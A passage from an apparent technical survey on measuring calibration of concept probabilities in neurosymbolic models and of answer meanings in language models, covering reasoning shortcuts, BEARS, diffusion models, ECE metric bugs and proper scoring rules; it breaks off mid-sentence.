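The in-distribution test set has 420 pairs of the kinds seen in training, and the out-of-distribution test set has 1,080 pairs covering all other combinations of the five digits. Counting order, there are 7 kinds of pairs in training and 18 others, which works out to 60 pairs of each kind in both test sets. A model with either shortcut would get every in-distribution sum right but only 42.9% of the digits. Out of distribution, it would get 38.9% of the digits right and only 5.6% of the sums, all of them 1 + 1.

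The published results are very close to this. DeepProbLog computes label probabilities exactly, and these experiments used it with independent concepts. It got 98.24% of sums and 42.76% of digits right in distribution, and 5.81% of sums and 38.97% of digits right out of distribution.

MNIST-Even-Odd uses all ten digits, but each training pair is either all even or all odd. The even sums are 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and the odd ones are 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. The value a model assigns to the digit 4 determines the values of the other even digits, and six solutions keep all of them between 0 and 9. The odd digits also have six solutions, so 36 combinations fit the training data. Marconato and colleagues count 49 shortcuts, which is the number of combinations if a digit may also be read as 10. Every wrong solution for the even digits gets all five of them wrong, and the same is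 true of the odd digits. A model can therefore get nearly all the sums right while getting hardly any digits right. The test sets have 960 in-distribution and 5,040 out-of-distribution pairs, again 60 of each kind.

### Training an ensemble to disagree

Marconato and colleagues used concept ECE to measure shortcut awareness when they introduced BEARS, the method that averages concept extractors trained one after another. Extractor number t is trained to maximise

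log p_t(y | x) + γ₁ · KL(p_t ‖ average of p₁, …, p_t) + γ₂ · H(p_t)

The left-hand term rewards correct labels. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new extractor's distribution over concepts is from the average distribution of all extractors so far, including the new one. H is the entropy of the new extractor's distribution, which is higher when the extractor is less certain.

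Suppose the first extractor is certain of the 3-2-3 shortcut. If a second extractor is certain of the same shortcut, the divergence between them is zero on a pair showing 2 and 3. If the second extractor is instead certain of the correct reading, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, the largest possible value with two extractors. Both readings give the right sum, so the second extractor can disagree with the first without losing label accuracy. Measuring the divergence requires no concept labels.

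The weights γ₁ and γ₂ need tuning. When they were too small, the extractors tended to learn the same shortcut. When they were too large, the extractors differed but sometimes fit the labels less well. Marconato and colleagues chose the weights by label fit and by how much the extractors differed. They set γ₂ to zero for the digit tasks. On the driving data set BDD-OIA, rewarding disagreement alone did not produce enough different shortcuts, so they also rewarded entropy.

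Marconato and colleagues compared BEARS with four other ways of making a model less overconfident. Two are the sampling methods described earlier, which switch off random neurons or draw random network weights. The third, deep ensembles, averages several networks as BEARS does, but the term that makes the networks differ does not take the rules into account. The last is a probabilistic concept bottleneck model, which outputs a normal distribution for each concept. Its training usually includes a loss on concept labels, but they had to turn this loss off because the tasks provide none.

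The table shows their results on MNIST-Half with DeepProbLog as the base model, averaged over five training runs. All values are ECEs in percentage points.

| Method | Labels | Concepts | Concepts, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 2 | 69 | 87 |
| Random neurons off | 2 | 69 | 86 |
| Random weights | 6 | 65 | 82 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck | 7 | 64 | 80 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 64 | 77 |
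| BEARS | 9 | 37 | 38 |

DeepProbLog's label probabilities were nearly perfectly calibrated while its concept probabilities were badly wrong, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem. The results were similar when the base model was the semantic loss, which penalises a network for breaking the rules, or logic tensor networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. BEARS's lowest concept ECE was 11 points, with logic tensor networks on MNIST-Even-Odd.

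BEARS worsened label calibration. With DeepProbLog, label ECE rose from 2 to 9 points on MNIST-Half and from 11 to 21 on MNIST-Even-Odd, although label accuracy did not fall on either task.

BEARS also did not correct the digits on MNIST-Half. Concept accuracy stayed at 43%, as expected if most extractors had one of the two shortcuts. For example, suppose five extractors each give 100% confidence to one reading, and they split three to two between the shortcuts. Their average would give 60% confidence to a wrong value for every 2, 3 and 4. These make up 4/7 of the test digits, so the ECE would be 34 points, close to the reported 37. An even split between the two shortcuts and the correct reading would give 33% confidence to each value. If ties were broken at random, a third of those predictions would be right and the ECE would be close to zero. BEARS therefore seems to have found both shortcuts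 more reliably than it found the correct reading.

### A score higher than full confidence allows

DeepProbLog's reported concept ECE of 69 points on MNIST-Half is too high to be an ordinary ECE. A model that is 100% certain of every digit and right about 42.8% of them has an ECE of 57.2 points. Confidence in a wrong prediction cannot exceed 100%, so any excess over 57.2 would have to come from underconfidence about digits the model reads correctly, which are almost all 0s and 1s. Out of distribution, the reported ECE is 86.7 points, while a fully confident model would have an ECE of 61.0. To reach 86.7, DeepProbLog's average confidence in its correct readings would have to be at most 34%.

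That is implausible. DeepProbLog gets 98% of in-distribution sums right with a label ECE of 2 points, so it must be confident about the sums. If the digits are independent, confidence in 0 + 0 and 0 + 1 requires confidence in each 0 and 1. The model classifies the two images separately, so it should be just as confident about those digits in new pairs.

Van Krieken and colleagues rescored the same training runs and reported 69.40 and 86.67 points, so the discrepancy remained. Neither paper explains it. The benchmark code may be binning something other than the confidence in the predicted digit. Van Krieken and colleagues adapted their evaluation from that code, so their scores on the digit tasks could be affected too.

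BEARS almost certainly reduces overconfidence, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. With an ordinary ECE, DeepProbLog would have started near 57 points instead of 69. Marconato and colleagues also computed entropies for each digit value, which provide separate evidence of the reduction. For the value 1, for example, they averaged the model's uncertainty about whether an image shows a 1 over all test images. BEARS was uncertain about every value except 0, while the other methods were confident about nearly all of them.

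The training sums determine how to label a 1, but the 4-1-2 shortcut also labels a 3 as a 1. A BEARS ensemble that includes this shortcut should therefore be uncertain whether an image of a 3 shows a 1. This uncertainty does not arise for 0, because no shortcut labels another digit as 0.

### The diffusion model's scores

Van Krieken and colleagues presented the neurosymbolic diffusion model at NeurIPS 2025. They trained it ten times on each task with different random seeds and compared it with five runs of each earlier model, taken from the BEARS experiments.

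The experiments compared two versions of the training term that rewards the model for spreading its probability. The conditional version rewards spreading only over concept vectors that fit the known label. Finding those vectors is easy for two digits because a computer can try every combination. The unconditional version is a substitute that takes less computation and rewards spreading over all concept vectors, including those that give the wrong sum.

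The table shows in-distribution concept accuracy and concept ECE, both in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, MNIST-Half | ECE, MNIST-Half | Accuracy, Even-Odd | ECE, Even-Odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 42.76 | 69.40 | 0.40 | 81.04 |
| BEARS with DeepProbLog | 43.26 | 36.81 | 0.48 | 28.82 |
| Diffusion, unconditional | 79.41 | 37.93 | 0.36 | 20.91 |
| Diffusion, conditional | 71.16 | 4.62 | 20.33 | 2.62 |

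With the conditional term, the diffusion model had by far the lowest ECE on both tasks. Without it, the model did about as well as BEARS on MNIST-Half and somewhat better on MNIST-Even-Odd. So even without the independence assumption, training has to push the model towards the right kind of uncertainty for it to be well calibrated.

The comparison between the two versions is not quite fair, because Van Krieken and colleagues tuned the model with the conditional term and then used the same settings for the unconditional version. The tuning used a validation set and included an extra search for a term weight that balanced calibration against accuracy. They found that the results can be sensitive to this weight. A high value slowed training considerably, and a low one could leave the model uncalibrated. Measuring concept calibration on a validation set requires concept labels, so a user who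 has only final labels could not tune the model this way.

The conditional model's accuracy on MNIST-Half, 71.16%, is close to what an even mix of the correct reading and the 4-1-2 shortcut would produce. This mix gets all the 0s and 1s right (42.9% of all digits) and, if it predicts each reading equally often, half of the other digits (another 28.6%), for a total of about 71.4%.

The network's design may favour this mix over the others, though this is a guess based on the accuracies, as the paper does not report how often each reading occurred. When the network fills in the remaining digit, its input includes that digit's image and the value already chosen for the other digit, but not the other image. Suppose a model mixed the correct reading with the 3-2-3 shortcut, and the first value came out as 3. If the image behind that value is a 3, the network should read the 2 next to it as 2. If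 the image is a 4 read as 3, the network should read the 2 as 3. The input is the same in both cases, so some of the sums would be wrong. A mix of the two shortcuts has the same problem when the first value is 2. The correct reading and the 4-1-2 shortcut never conflict in this way.

The unconditional model's high ECE on MNIST-Half seems to have a different cause from DeepProbLog's. The unconditional model got only 20.6% of the digits wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 20.6 of its 37.93 points. If the score is an ordinary ECE, the remaining 17 or more points come from underconfidence, which would make sense for a model rewarded for spreading probability over digits that do not fit the sum.

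On MNIST-Even-Odd, both versions appear to have had similar average confidence. The unconditional model was almost never right, so its ECE of 20.91 is nearly the same as its average confidence. The conditional model's average confidence must be within about 3 points of its accuracy of roughly 20%. Its lower ECE is therefore due almost entirely to its higher accuracy. The low ECE means only that the model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy. An accuracy of 20% is still poor for reading digits, though slightly better than the one in six expected from choosing at random among the six readings.

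### How close the lowest scores are to the noise floor

The two digits in a pair are nearly always both right or both wrong here, which is the worst case for paired digits. When van Krieken and colleagues ran the program on the conditional model's most frequent digit pair, the sum was right in 99% of MNIST-Half cases and 98% of MNIST-Even-Odd cases. If the sum is right, the digits must be either both right or both wrong. The test sets therefore provide roughly 420 and 960 independent cases, rather than 840 and 1,920.

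The diffusion model's measured ECE on MNIST-Half is 4.62 points, with a standard deviation of 2.71 between training runs. For comparison, a perfectly calibrated model could be certain of every 0 and 1 and split evenly between two readings of the other digits. With 1,000 draws and ten equal-width bins, its expected ECE would be about 1.6 points, mostly because the number of test pairs is limited. If its confidences on the ambiguous digits were spread evenly between 50% and 100% instead, label noise alone would produce an ECE of about 2.6 points.

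On MNIST-Even-Odd, a perfectly calibrated model that splits evenly between six readings would still have an expected calibration error of about 1.7 points. Most of this error comes from sampling, because the most frequent of six equally likely values makes up 18.3% of 1,000 draws on average, while its true probability is 16.7%. The diffusion model's error is 2.62 points, with a standard deviation of 1.16.

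Both measured scores are therefore one to three points above the floor, which is about the standard deviation between runs. Averaging over ten runs or over concepts does not remove the floor. The results are good evidence that the conditional model is much better calibrated than BEARS on these tasks, but the test sets are too small to rank it against another model with an ECE of, say, 2 or 3 points.

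### One value printed for two test sets

Van Krieken and colleagues report the same out-of-distribution concept ECE for the conditional model on MNIST-Half and MNIST-Even-Odd, 11.17 with a standard deviation of 1.35. The two test sets differ in their digits, their pairs and their size, and the model's accuracy is 61.84% on one and 14.25% on the other. Ten training runs on each task are very unlikely to give the same mean and standard deviation to two decimal places, so one of the two results is probably a copying error.

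Both accuracies are compatible with an ECE of 11.17, so it is not possible to tell from the other results which one is wrong. The paper also has a smaller discrepancy. An appendix gives the out-of-distribution concept accuracy on MNIST-Even-Odd as 15.60%, while the main results give 14.25% for the same voting rule.

If 11.17 is right for at least one task, calibration got worse on new pairs by more than noise can explain. The noise floor for 1,080 pairs is below 4 points even if the confidences are near 50% and the digits in each pair are fully dependent. In that case, a user who relied on the in-distribution ECE would underestimate the calibration error on unfamiliar combinations. But neither value is safe to cite for a particular task until someone recomputes both.

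### Driving scenes and the metric bugs

In BDD-OIA, the model decides from a real dashcam image which of four actions are possible: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. It derives the actions by applying rules to the 21 concepts, such as a red light, a pedestrian or a solid line on the left. The rules leave many concepts ambiguous. For example, an obstacle on the left and a solid line on the left both rule out a left turn, so a model can confuse them without making a wrong decision.

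Besides its test images, the data set has about 16,000 training images and 2,000 validation images. An object-detection network trained on other data converts each image into a list of numerical features, and the concept extractor takes these features as input.

Marconato and colleagues reported an average concept ECE of 84 points for DeepProbLog on this task and 58 for BEARS. The same runs gave very different numbers after van Krieken and colleagues corrected bugs in the metric code. The table also shows F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the concepts present and rarely reports absent ones. All values are in percent, averaged over concepts or actions.

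| Measure | Model | Original code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept ECE | DeepProbLog | 84 | 38.89 |
| Concept ECE | BEARS | 58 | 16.00 |
| Concept F1 | DeepProbLog | 34 | 10.41 |
| Concept F1 | BEARS | 42 | 19.25 |
| Action F1 | DeepProbLog | 72 | 63.71 |
| Action F1 | BEARS | 70 | 60.80 |

After the correction, both models look much better calibrated but much worse at recognising concepts. BEARS still has the lower concept ECE, and its lead over DeepProbLog shrank only from 26 to 23 points. The original concept ECE of BEARS, 58 points, was more than three times the corrected value.

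Van Krieken and colleagues do not describe the bugs. The Ecosyste.ms index page *bears*, which reproduces the documentation of the BEARS code, covers the data sets and evaluation options but does not mention a correction.

The original results showed signs of an error. Marconato and colleagues also divided the 21 concepts into three groups and reported an ECE for each group. For BEARS, the ECE was 14 points for concepts related to moving forward or stopping, 10 for right turns and 2 for left turns. If these are averages over the concepts in each group, the average over all 21 concepts cannot exceed 14 points, yet the reported value was 58. Pooling the concepts within each group could lower the group scores through cancellation, but only an extraordinary amount of cancellation would explain this difference.

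Van Krieken and colleagues report corrected BDD-OIA scores for DeepProbLog and BEARS, but not for the four rival methods. The original score of 68 points for the probabilistic concept bottleneck model, for example, cannot be compared with the corrected 16.00 for BEARS. It is therefore unclear whether BEARS is still the best calibrated of the methods that Marconato and colleagues tested on this task.

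On BDD-OIA, the diffusion model had a concept ECE of 18.86, slightly worse than BEARS, and van Krieken and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. Its concept F1 was also slightly worse, at 18.50, but its action F1 was slightly better, at 61.67. The diffusion model therefore did not have the large advantage on real images that it had on the digit tasks. Test-set noise is a minor issue here, because it sets a floor of about one point for each concept, far below any of these scores.

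### Using concept confidence to choose labels

Another way to test concept confidences is to use them to choose which concepts to label. A shortcut-aware model should be least confident about the concepts that most need labels, so labelling those concepts first should fix its mistakes faster than labelling concepts at random. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a task based on Kandinsky patterns, images of simple coloured shapes.

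Each image in this task contains three objects, each a square, circle or triangle in red, blue or yellow. The model receives two images that share a pattern, such as all objects having the same colour, and must predict whether a third image fits it. The patterns depend only on how the objects compare with each other, so a model can swap red with blue, or even colours with shapes, and still answer correctly.

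Marconato and colleagues first gave the model the shape and colour of ten red squares. This was enough for the model to learn to answer correctly, but through a shortcut. In each later round, they computed the entropy of the model's joint distribution over shape and colour for every training object, then gave the model the true shape and colour of the ten objects with the highest entropy.

Concept accuracy rose above 90% after 50 of these labels with BEARS, but levelled off at about 75% with DeepProbLog alone, no better than when the objects were chosen at random. DeepProbLog's confidences therefore did not help to find its mistakes, while those of BEARS helped to identify objects worth labelling.

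The result does not depend on the ECE code, so it is useful support for the claim that BEARS is more aware of its shortcuts. The experiment also tests whether the uncertainty is highest on the right objects, which ECE does not measure directly. But the result comes from a single artificial task in which the model received each object already cut out of its image. Marconato and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on the driving data, where labels would be more expensive and the concepts harder to recognise.

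## Measurements on language models with sampled answers

Language models trained only to predict how text continues are often well calibrated when they answer briefly. On competition mathematics, three such models had calibration errors of 2 to 3 percentage points. Their errors were above 20 points when they reasoned before answering. Their instruction-tuned versions had errors of 10 to 95 points. These measurements use the method for sampled concepts, with the meaning of an answer as the concept.

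### The probability of a meaning

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the exact probability of that text. But the answer to "What is the capital of France?" can be "Paris", "It's Paris" or any of countless longer sentences. The probability that the answer to question x has meaning k is a sum over all texts z:

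p(k | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · 1[B(x, z) = k]

Here the function B maps each text to its meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) call it the collapsing function in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The formula is the same as the one for a neurosymbolic predictor's label probability, with B in place of the program φ.

*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a medical example. A model assigns probability 0.45 to "urgent review" and 0.15 to "immediate escalation", which mean the same thing, so their shared meaning has probability 0.60. Under a reworded prompt, the two phrases might get 0.20 and 0.40, which would change the most likely phrase but not the sum.

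When only a few phrases are permitted, an evaluator can add up their probabilities. Answers to open questions can be worded in too many ways for this, so the evaluator samples answers and groups them by meaning, as in Sem-ECE.

### The experiment

Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. The confidence is the share of answers that fall in the largest group with the same meaning, and the prediction is right if that meaning matches the reference answer.

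The study used four sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions chosen to be hard). It used 10,000 questions from each set, or all of them if there were fewer. The models came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had roughly 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Some were base models, which have had only pretraining on text, and others were instruction-tuned. Each prompt contained five worked examples in one of three styles: a short phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, chain-of-thought reasoning followed by an answer. The study included more than 650 evaluations.

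The score was smooth ECE with a fixed smoothing width of 0.05, which behaves much like ordinary ECE with bins 5 percentage points wide. The table shows this score in percentage points for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Model and answer style | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short phrase | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Base, sentence | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Base, reasoning | 23.0 | 20.3 | 20.2 |
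| Instruction-tuned, short phrase | 94.1 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| Instruction-tuned, sentence | 49.0 | 50.7 | 50.4 |
| Instruction-tuned, reasoning | 9.9 | 12.6 | 15.4 |

Nearly all base models were well calibrated on all four question sets when they answered with a phrase or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, and even models with under a billion parameters did well. Errors of 2 or 3 points are close to the smallest that 50 draws can resolve, because choosing the most frequent answer inflates its share.

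The errors of about 95 points look suspicious, because an overconfident model can only score that badly if it is almost certain and gets at least 95% of the questions wrong. Answer extraction may have failed. Nakkiran and colleagues noticed that Qwen models often reasoned even when the prompt asked for a single word, and for short answers in mathematics they discarded responses with more than about 15 characters before the first line break. In their default mode, Qwen3 models open their reasoning with a short marker on its own line. If the models ran in that mode, the marker would pass the filter and be taken as the answer, so all 50 sampled answers would be identical and wrong. This is a guess, but it is a reason not to cite the 95 points as a measure of the effect of instruction tuning.

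A comparison of three related models isolates the effect of tuning better. The first was Mistral-7B, a base model. The second was a version fine-tuned on example conversations with the same loss as in pretraining. The third was trained further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. DPO is an alternative to reinforcement learning (RL). Nakkiran and colleagues attributed miscalibration to "RL instruction-tuning" in the abstract of the 2025 version, but to instruction-tuning procedures in general in the abstract published at the ICLR conference in 2026.

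By contrast, reasoning made base models underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, for example, the most frequent answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 draws. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

### Why pretraining might produce calibration

Suppose a base model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording of its top answer by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, would lower its confidence to 60% and its average log loss by about 0.023. Pretraining minimises log loss, so a model with this flaw could still be improved easily on its own training objective. Nakkiran and colleagues' proposed explanation generalises this example, but only part of it has been proved.

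They prove that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind whose factor depends only on the confidence can lower its log loss. The theorem holds for any model, collapsing function and distribution of questions. They also prove, more generally, that a model is nearly calibrated if and only if such corrections can lower its log loss by at most a small amount.

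The next step is to assume that pretraining makes every correction the model could easily learn. An earlier theorem supports a weaker claim. Roughly, if small networks can represent a set of corrections, and we find the lowest-loss network among somewhat larger ones, then those corrections would improve it little. Real pretraining does not search for the lowest loss in that way.

It remains to say which corrections are easy. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting its confidence in "Paris" with the first token. Let g be the probability that the finished answer will have the top meaning, given the text up to and including a candidate token. The corrected probability of that token is its original probability times

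1 + (f − 1) · g

followed by rescaling, where f is the correction factor, 0.64 in the example. If opening with "Paris" makes the top meaning certain, its probability is multiplied by 0.64. If opening with "The" leaves the chance of that meaning at 70%, the multiplier is 0.75. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make this correction if it has access to g. Their proof shows that the correction is easy to represent, but not that training will find it.

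The theory therefore predicts that a base model will be calibrated if it can estimate the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything. It does not need to identify the right answer. This is plausible for a simple factual question, but usually not for a long calculation, where the model needs the reasoning to reach an answer. The theory does not cover models trained with reinforcement learning or DPO, because these methods do not minimise log loss on text.

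To test the prediction, the researchers trained small add-on modules to output the distribution of a model's final answers directly from the question, using five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles on GSM8K. The modules did badly in the reasoning cases and when the smallest model answered in sentences, and these cases also had high calibration errors. The test requires no correct answers, so it is attractive where labels are scarce. But the experiment covered only 15 cases from one model family on one data set, and most of the pattern comes from the reasoning cases, so any other explanation of why reasoning harms calibration would fit the results about as well.

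### Errors in grouping

Free-text answers have no fixed list of values, unlike a concept such as "red light", so the evaluator needs a second model or a set of rules to decide which answers agree. For mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues mostly extracted the final number or formula and compared strings. For trivia and factual questions, they used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to decide whether two answers meant the same thing and to shorten full sentences to their core answer.

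Grouping the answers incorrectly can change both the confidence and the correctness of the prediction. Suppose the correct answer is Seattle, and the 50 sampled answers include 18 of "Seattle", 12 of "Seattle, WA" and 20 of "Tacoma". Correct grouping gives the right prediction with 60% confidence. If the grouping model treats the two spellings of Seattle as different answers, the prediction becomes Tacoma, which is wrong, with 40% confidence. Drawing more answers would not correct this grouping error.

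Wrongly merging answers raises confidence. *Functional Entropy* (2026) describes a grouping model, trained on ordinary language, that tended to put all computer programs into one group, so confidence was at its maximum whether or not the code worked. Nakkiran and colleagues' shortening step can also merge different answers, because its rules keep only the most specific part of a place name. "Portland, Oregon" and "Portland, Maine" would both become "Portland".

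*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares automatic grouping with grouping by people. On questions where the human rater found that all answers meant the same, a language model judge put about 20% of the answer pairs in different groups. If it split off one smaller group on each question, a unanimous answer would get a confidence of about 89% instead of 100%.

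The judgements can also contradict each other. For example, answer A may match B, and B may match C, while A does not match C. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by comparing each new answer only with the first member of each existing group. The order of the answers can then affect the groups and therefore the confidence.

### Evidence from 2026

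None of the 2026 studies discussed here repeats the full comparison of base and tuned models, but several test parts of it. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, also found that instruction-tuned models had poorly calibrated confidence over meanings, and that fitting a single temperature on separate data improved calibration. Temperatures below 1 exaggerate the model's preferences, so a calibrated model would look overconfident. For example, if a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, sampling at the common setting of 0.5 produces the first answer 84% of the time.

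Yu and colleagues found a partial counterexample to the claim that reinforcement learning breaks calibration. They trained three models on 10,000 questions, either with a reward for correct answers alone or with an added reward for agreement among correct answers and disagreement among wrong ones. The table shows the average ECE over four sets of questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Before training | Reward for correctness | With added reward |
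|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 17.3 | 18.6 | 10.8 |
| Qwen | 25.9 | 25.8 | 11.1 |
| Mistral | 20.1 | 20.6 | 13.0 |

Rewarding correctness alone hardly changed the calibration error. However, the Llama model was already instruction-tuned, so much of the damage to its calibration may have happened before this training. The scores are also not directly comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, because confidence here is e^(−H), where H is the entropy of the answer groups' shares. For two groups with shares of 90% and 10%, this gives a confidence of 72% instead of the larger group's 90%.

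The chat format may explain some of the overconfidence that others attribute to tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) report in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

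Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. With reasoning on, wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten combinations of model size and data set. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, two wrong answers matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. When a wrong answer repeats across samples, the model appears confident in it. Agreement also separated right from wrong answers slightly less well with reasoning on. Althoubi did not measure the ECE of agreement, so these results support the claim that reasoning makes agreement less informative, but they don't show how large the calibration errors are.

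Studies disagree on whether sampling is the best way to obtain a confidence. For a Qwen reasoning model on SimpleQA, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) reports a root-mean-square ECE of 25 points for sampled shares and 78 points for confidence that the model stated as a number. In contrast, *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that agreement between samples consistently performed worse than stated confidence.

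Matta and colleagues also question whether sampled shares behave like probabilities. They used questions that take two steps to answer, and compared the model's confidence in the whole answer with its confidence in the second step when given the first. The second step alone is easier, but the model was less confident in it than in the whole answer for 31% of the questions. They drew only 16 answers per question, which gives a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, so sampling noise probably caused some of these reversals.

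There is little evidence on the calibration of the newest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the published reports for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and six other models or model families. The five commercial models that Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested were badly overconfident, as one would expect after instruction tuning. But their makers do not release the base versions, so outsiders cannot check whether those were calibrated.

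### Which results apply to concept extractors

The same estimator applies to concepts, and it is simpler there because nothing needs to be grouped. The explanation for good calibration applies to concepts only if the training data contains concept labels.

Pretraining text contains answers, so misplaced confidence in an answer raises the training loss. A neurosymbolic predictor, however, usually learns only from final labels. With the program φ in place of the collapsing function B, the theorem applies to those labels, and their confidences are calibrated exactly when no simple correction lowers the label loss. Because of reasoning shortcuts, the label loss can be low even when the concepts are wrong, so the theorem gives no reason to expect calibrated concepts. On MNIST-Half, for example, DeepProbLog's labels are well calibrated but its concepts are badly calibrated.

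Concept labels would restore the incentive for calibration but would not guarantee calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that base language models are calibrated more reliably than image classifiers because developers stop pretraining before the loss on new text starts to rise. Classifier developers often keep training as long as accuracy improves, even when the loss on new images is rising. A concept extractor trained for many rounds on a few labelled images could become overconfident in the same way.

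The theory also requires test questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that, on TruthfulQA, wrong answers showed more disagreement among samples than right answers in only about 58% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A driving model trained on daytime images and tested at night would have a similar mismatch between training and test data.

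The add-on test would also work on a diffusion model that draws concepts one at a time. An evaluator could train a small network to predict the sampled marginals from the image, without any concept labels. But if the diffusion model had been trained only on final labels, a good result would not be evidence that its concept probabilities are calibrated, because a model that always draws the swapped digits is just as easy to predict as one that always draws the correct digits.

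## Counterexamples: what the score does not show

A model can have a concept ECE of zero without using its input at all. Another model can classify every digit correctly, give probabilities as uncertain as its ambiguous training data warrants, and still have an ECE of 66 percentage points on the ambiguous digits. In both cases, a second measure such as accuracy or the Brier score helps readers judge the model more sensibly. Two other limits are harder to overcome. ECE describes calibration only under the conditions in the test set, and computing it requires concept labels that most users of these models lack.

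### A model that ignores its input

Suppose 200 of 1,000 dashcam images show a pedestrian. A model that gives every image a 20% chance of containing a pedestrian has an ECE of zero, because that probability matches the observed frequency. The ECE is zero even though the model gives an empty motorway the same probability as a crowded crossing.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that predicting the overall accuracy every time pushes ECE towards zero. A concept extractor trained only on final labels is unlikely to do this by itself, since nothing in its training data shows how common an ambiguous concept is. But recalibrating a weak extractor on labelled images can move its probabilities towards the base rate, which lowers its ECE without making it any better at recognising pedestrians.

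Unlike the constant model, a detector might give 200 images a 90% chance of a pedestrian and the other 800 a 10% chance. Suppose a pedestrian appears in 160 of the 200 and 40 of the 800. If we bin the probability of a pedestrian, the gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 6 points. The constant model has a lower ECE, even though it can't distinguish images with pedestrians from those without.

Accuracy correctly ranks the detector (92%) above the constant model (80%). It is less helpful for rare concepts. If only 1% of images showed a pedestrian, a model that never predicted one would be 99% accurate. Its F1 score, which van Krieken and colleagues report for BDD-OIA, would be zero because the model finds no pedestrians.

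A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, avoids the problem because its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. If an event has probability q and the model gives it probability p, the expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right does not depend on the model's answer. The first is zero only when p = q, so any other answer makes the expected score worse.

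The same algebra splits the Brier score of a whole test set into two parts. Let r be the observed frequency of the event among the cases that received probability p. Then

Brier score = average of (p − r)² + average of r(1 − r)

The average of (p − r)² is the calibration part, and the average of r(1 − r) is the refinement part. The refinement part is low when the model separates the cases into groups where the event almost always or almost never happens.

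| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 20% | 80% | 0 points | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Detector | 92% | 6 points | 0.004 | 0.070 | 0.074 |

The detector does slightly worse on calibration, but its improvement on refinement is much larger. Meteorologists call this improvement, here 0.160 − 0.070 = 0.090, resolution. The split into calibration and refinement is exact because each model gives only one or two different probabilities. If a bin contains a range of probabilities, the split includes small extra terms.

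Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, and Dai and colleagues use it to show how much information a base-rate model leaves unused. The model's expected log loss exceeds the lowest achievable value by the mutual information between input and outcome, which is all the information the input contains about the outcome. If the exact probabilities in the pedestrian example were 80% for the 200 images and 5% for the others, the constant model's expected log loss would be 0.50, which is 0.24 above the lowest achievable value.

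### Same marginals, different joint distributions

Suppose half the image pairs in a test set from the two-digit task show (0, 1) and half show (1, 0). The shortcut-aware model gives each of these vectors 50%, while the coin-flip model gives each of the four possible vectors 25%. The two models have the same marginals and both have a concept ECE of zero, but only the shortcut-aware model always gets the label right.

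The table also includes the correct and swapped readers. The joint Brier score sums the squared differences between each of the four vectors' probabilities and its outcome, which is 1 for the true vector and 0 for the others. Joint entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vectors.

| Model | Concept ECE | Probability of the correct label | Joint Brier score | Joint entropy |
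|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reader | 0 points | 100% | 0 | 0 bits |
| Swapped reader | 100 points | 100% | 2 | 0 bits |
| Shortcut-aware | 0 points | 100% | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| Coin flips | 0 points | 50% | 0.75 | 2 bits |

Label scores separate the coin flips from the shortcut-aware model but cannot detect the swapped reader. The joint Brier score separates all four.

An evaluator can estimate the joint Brier score from a model's draws without knowing any exact probabilities. For one input, it is

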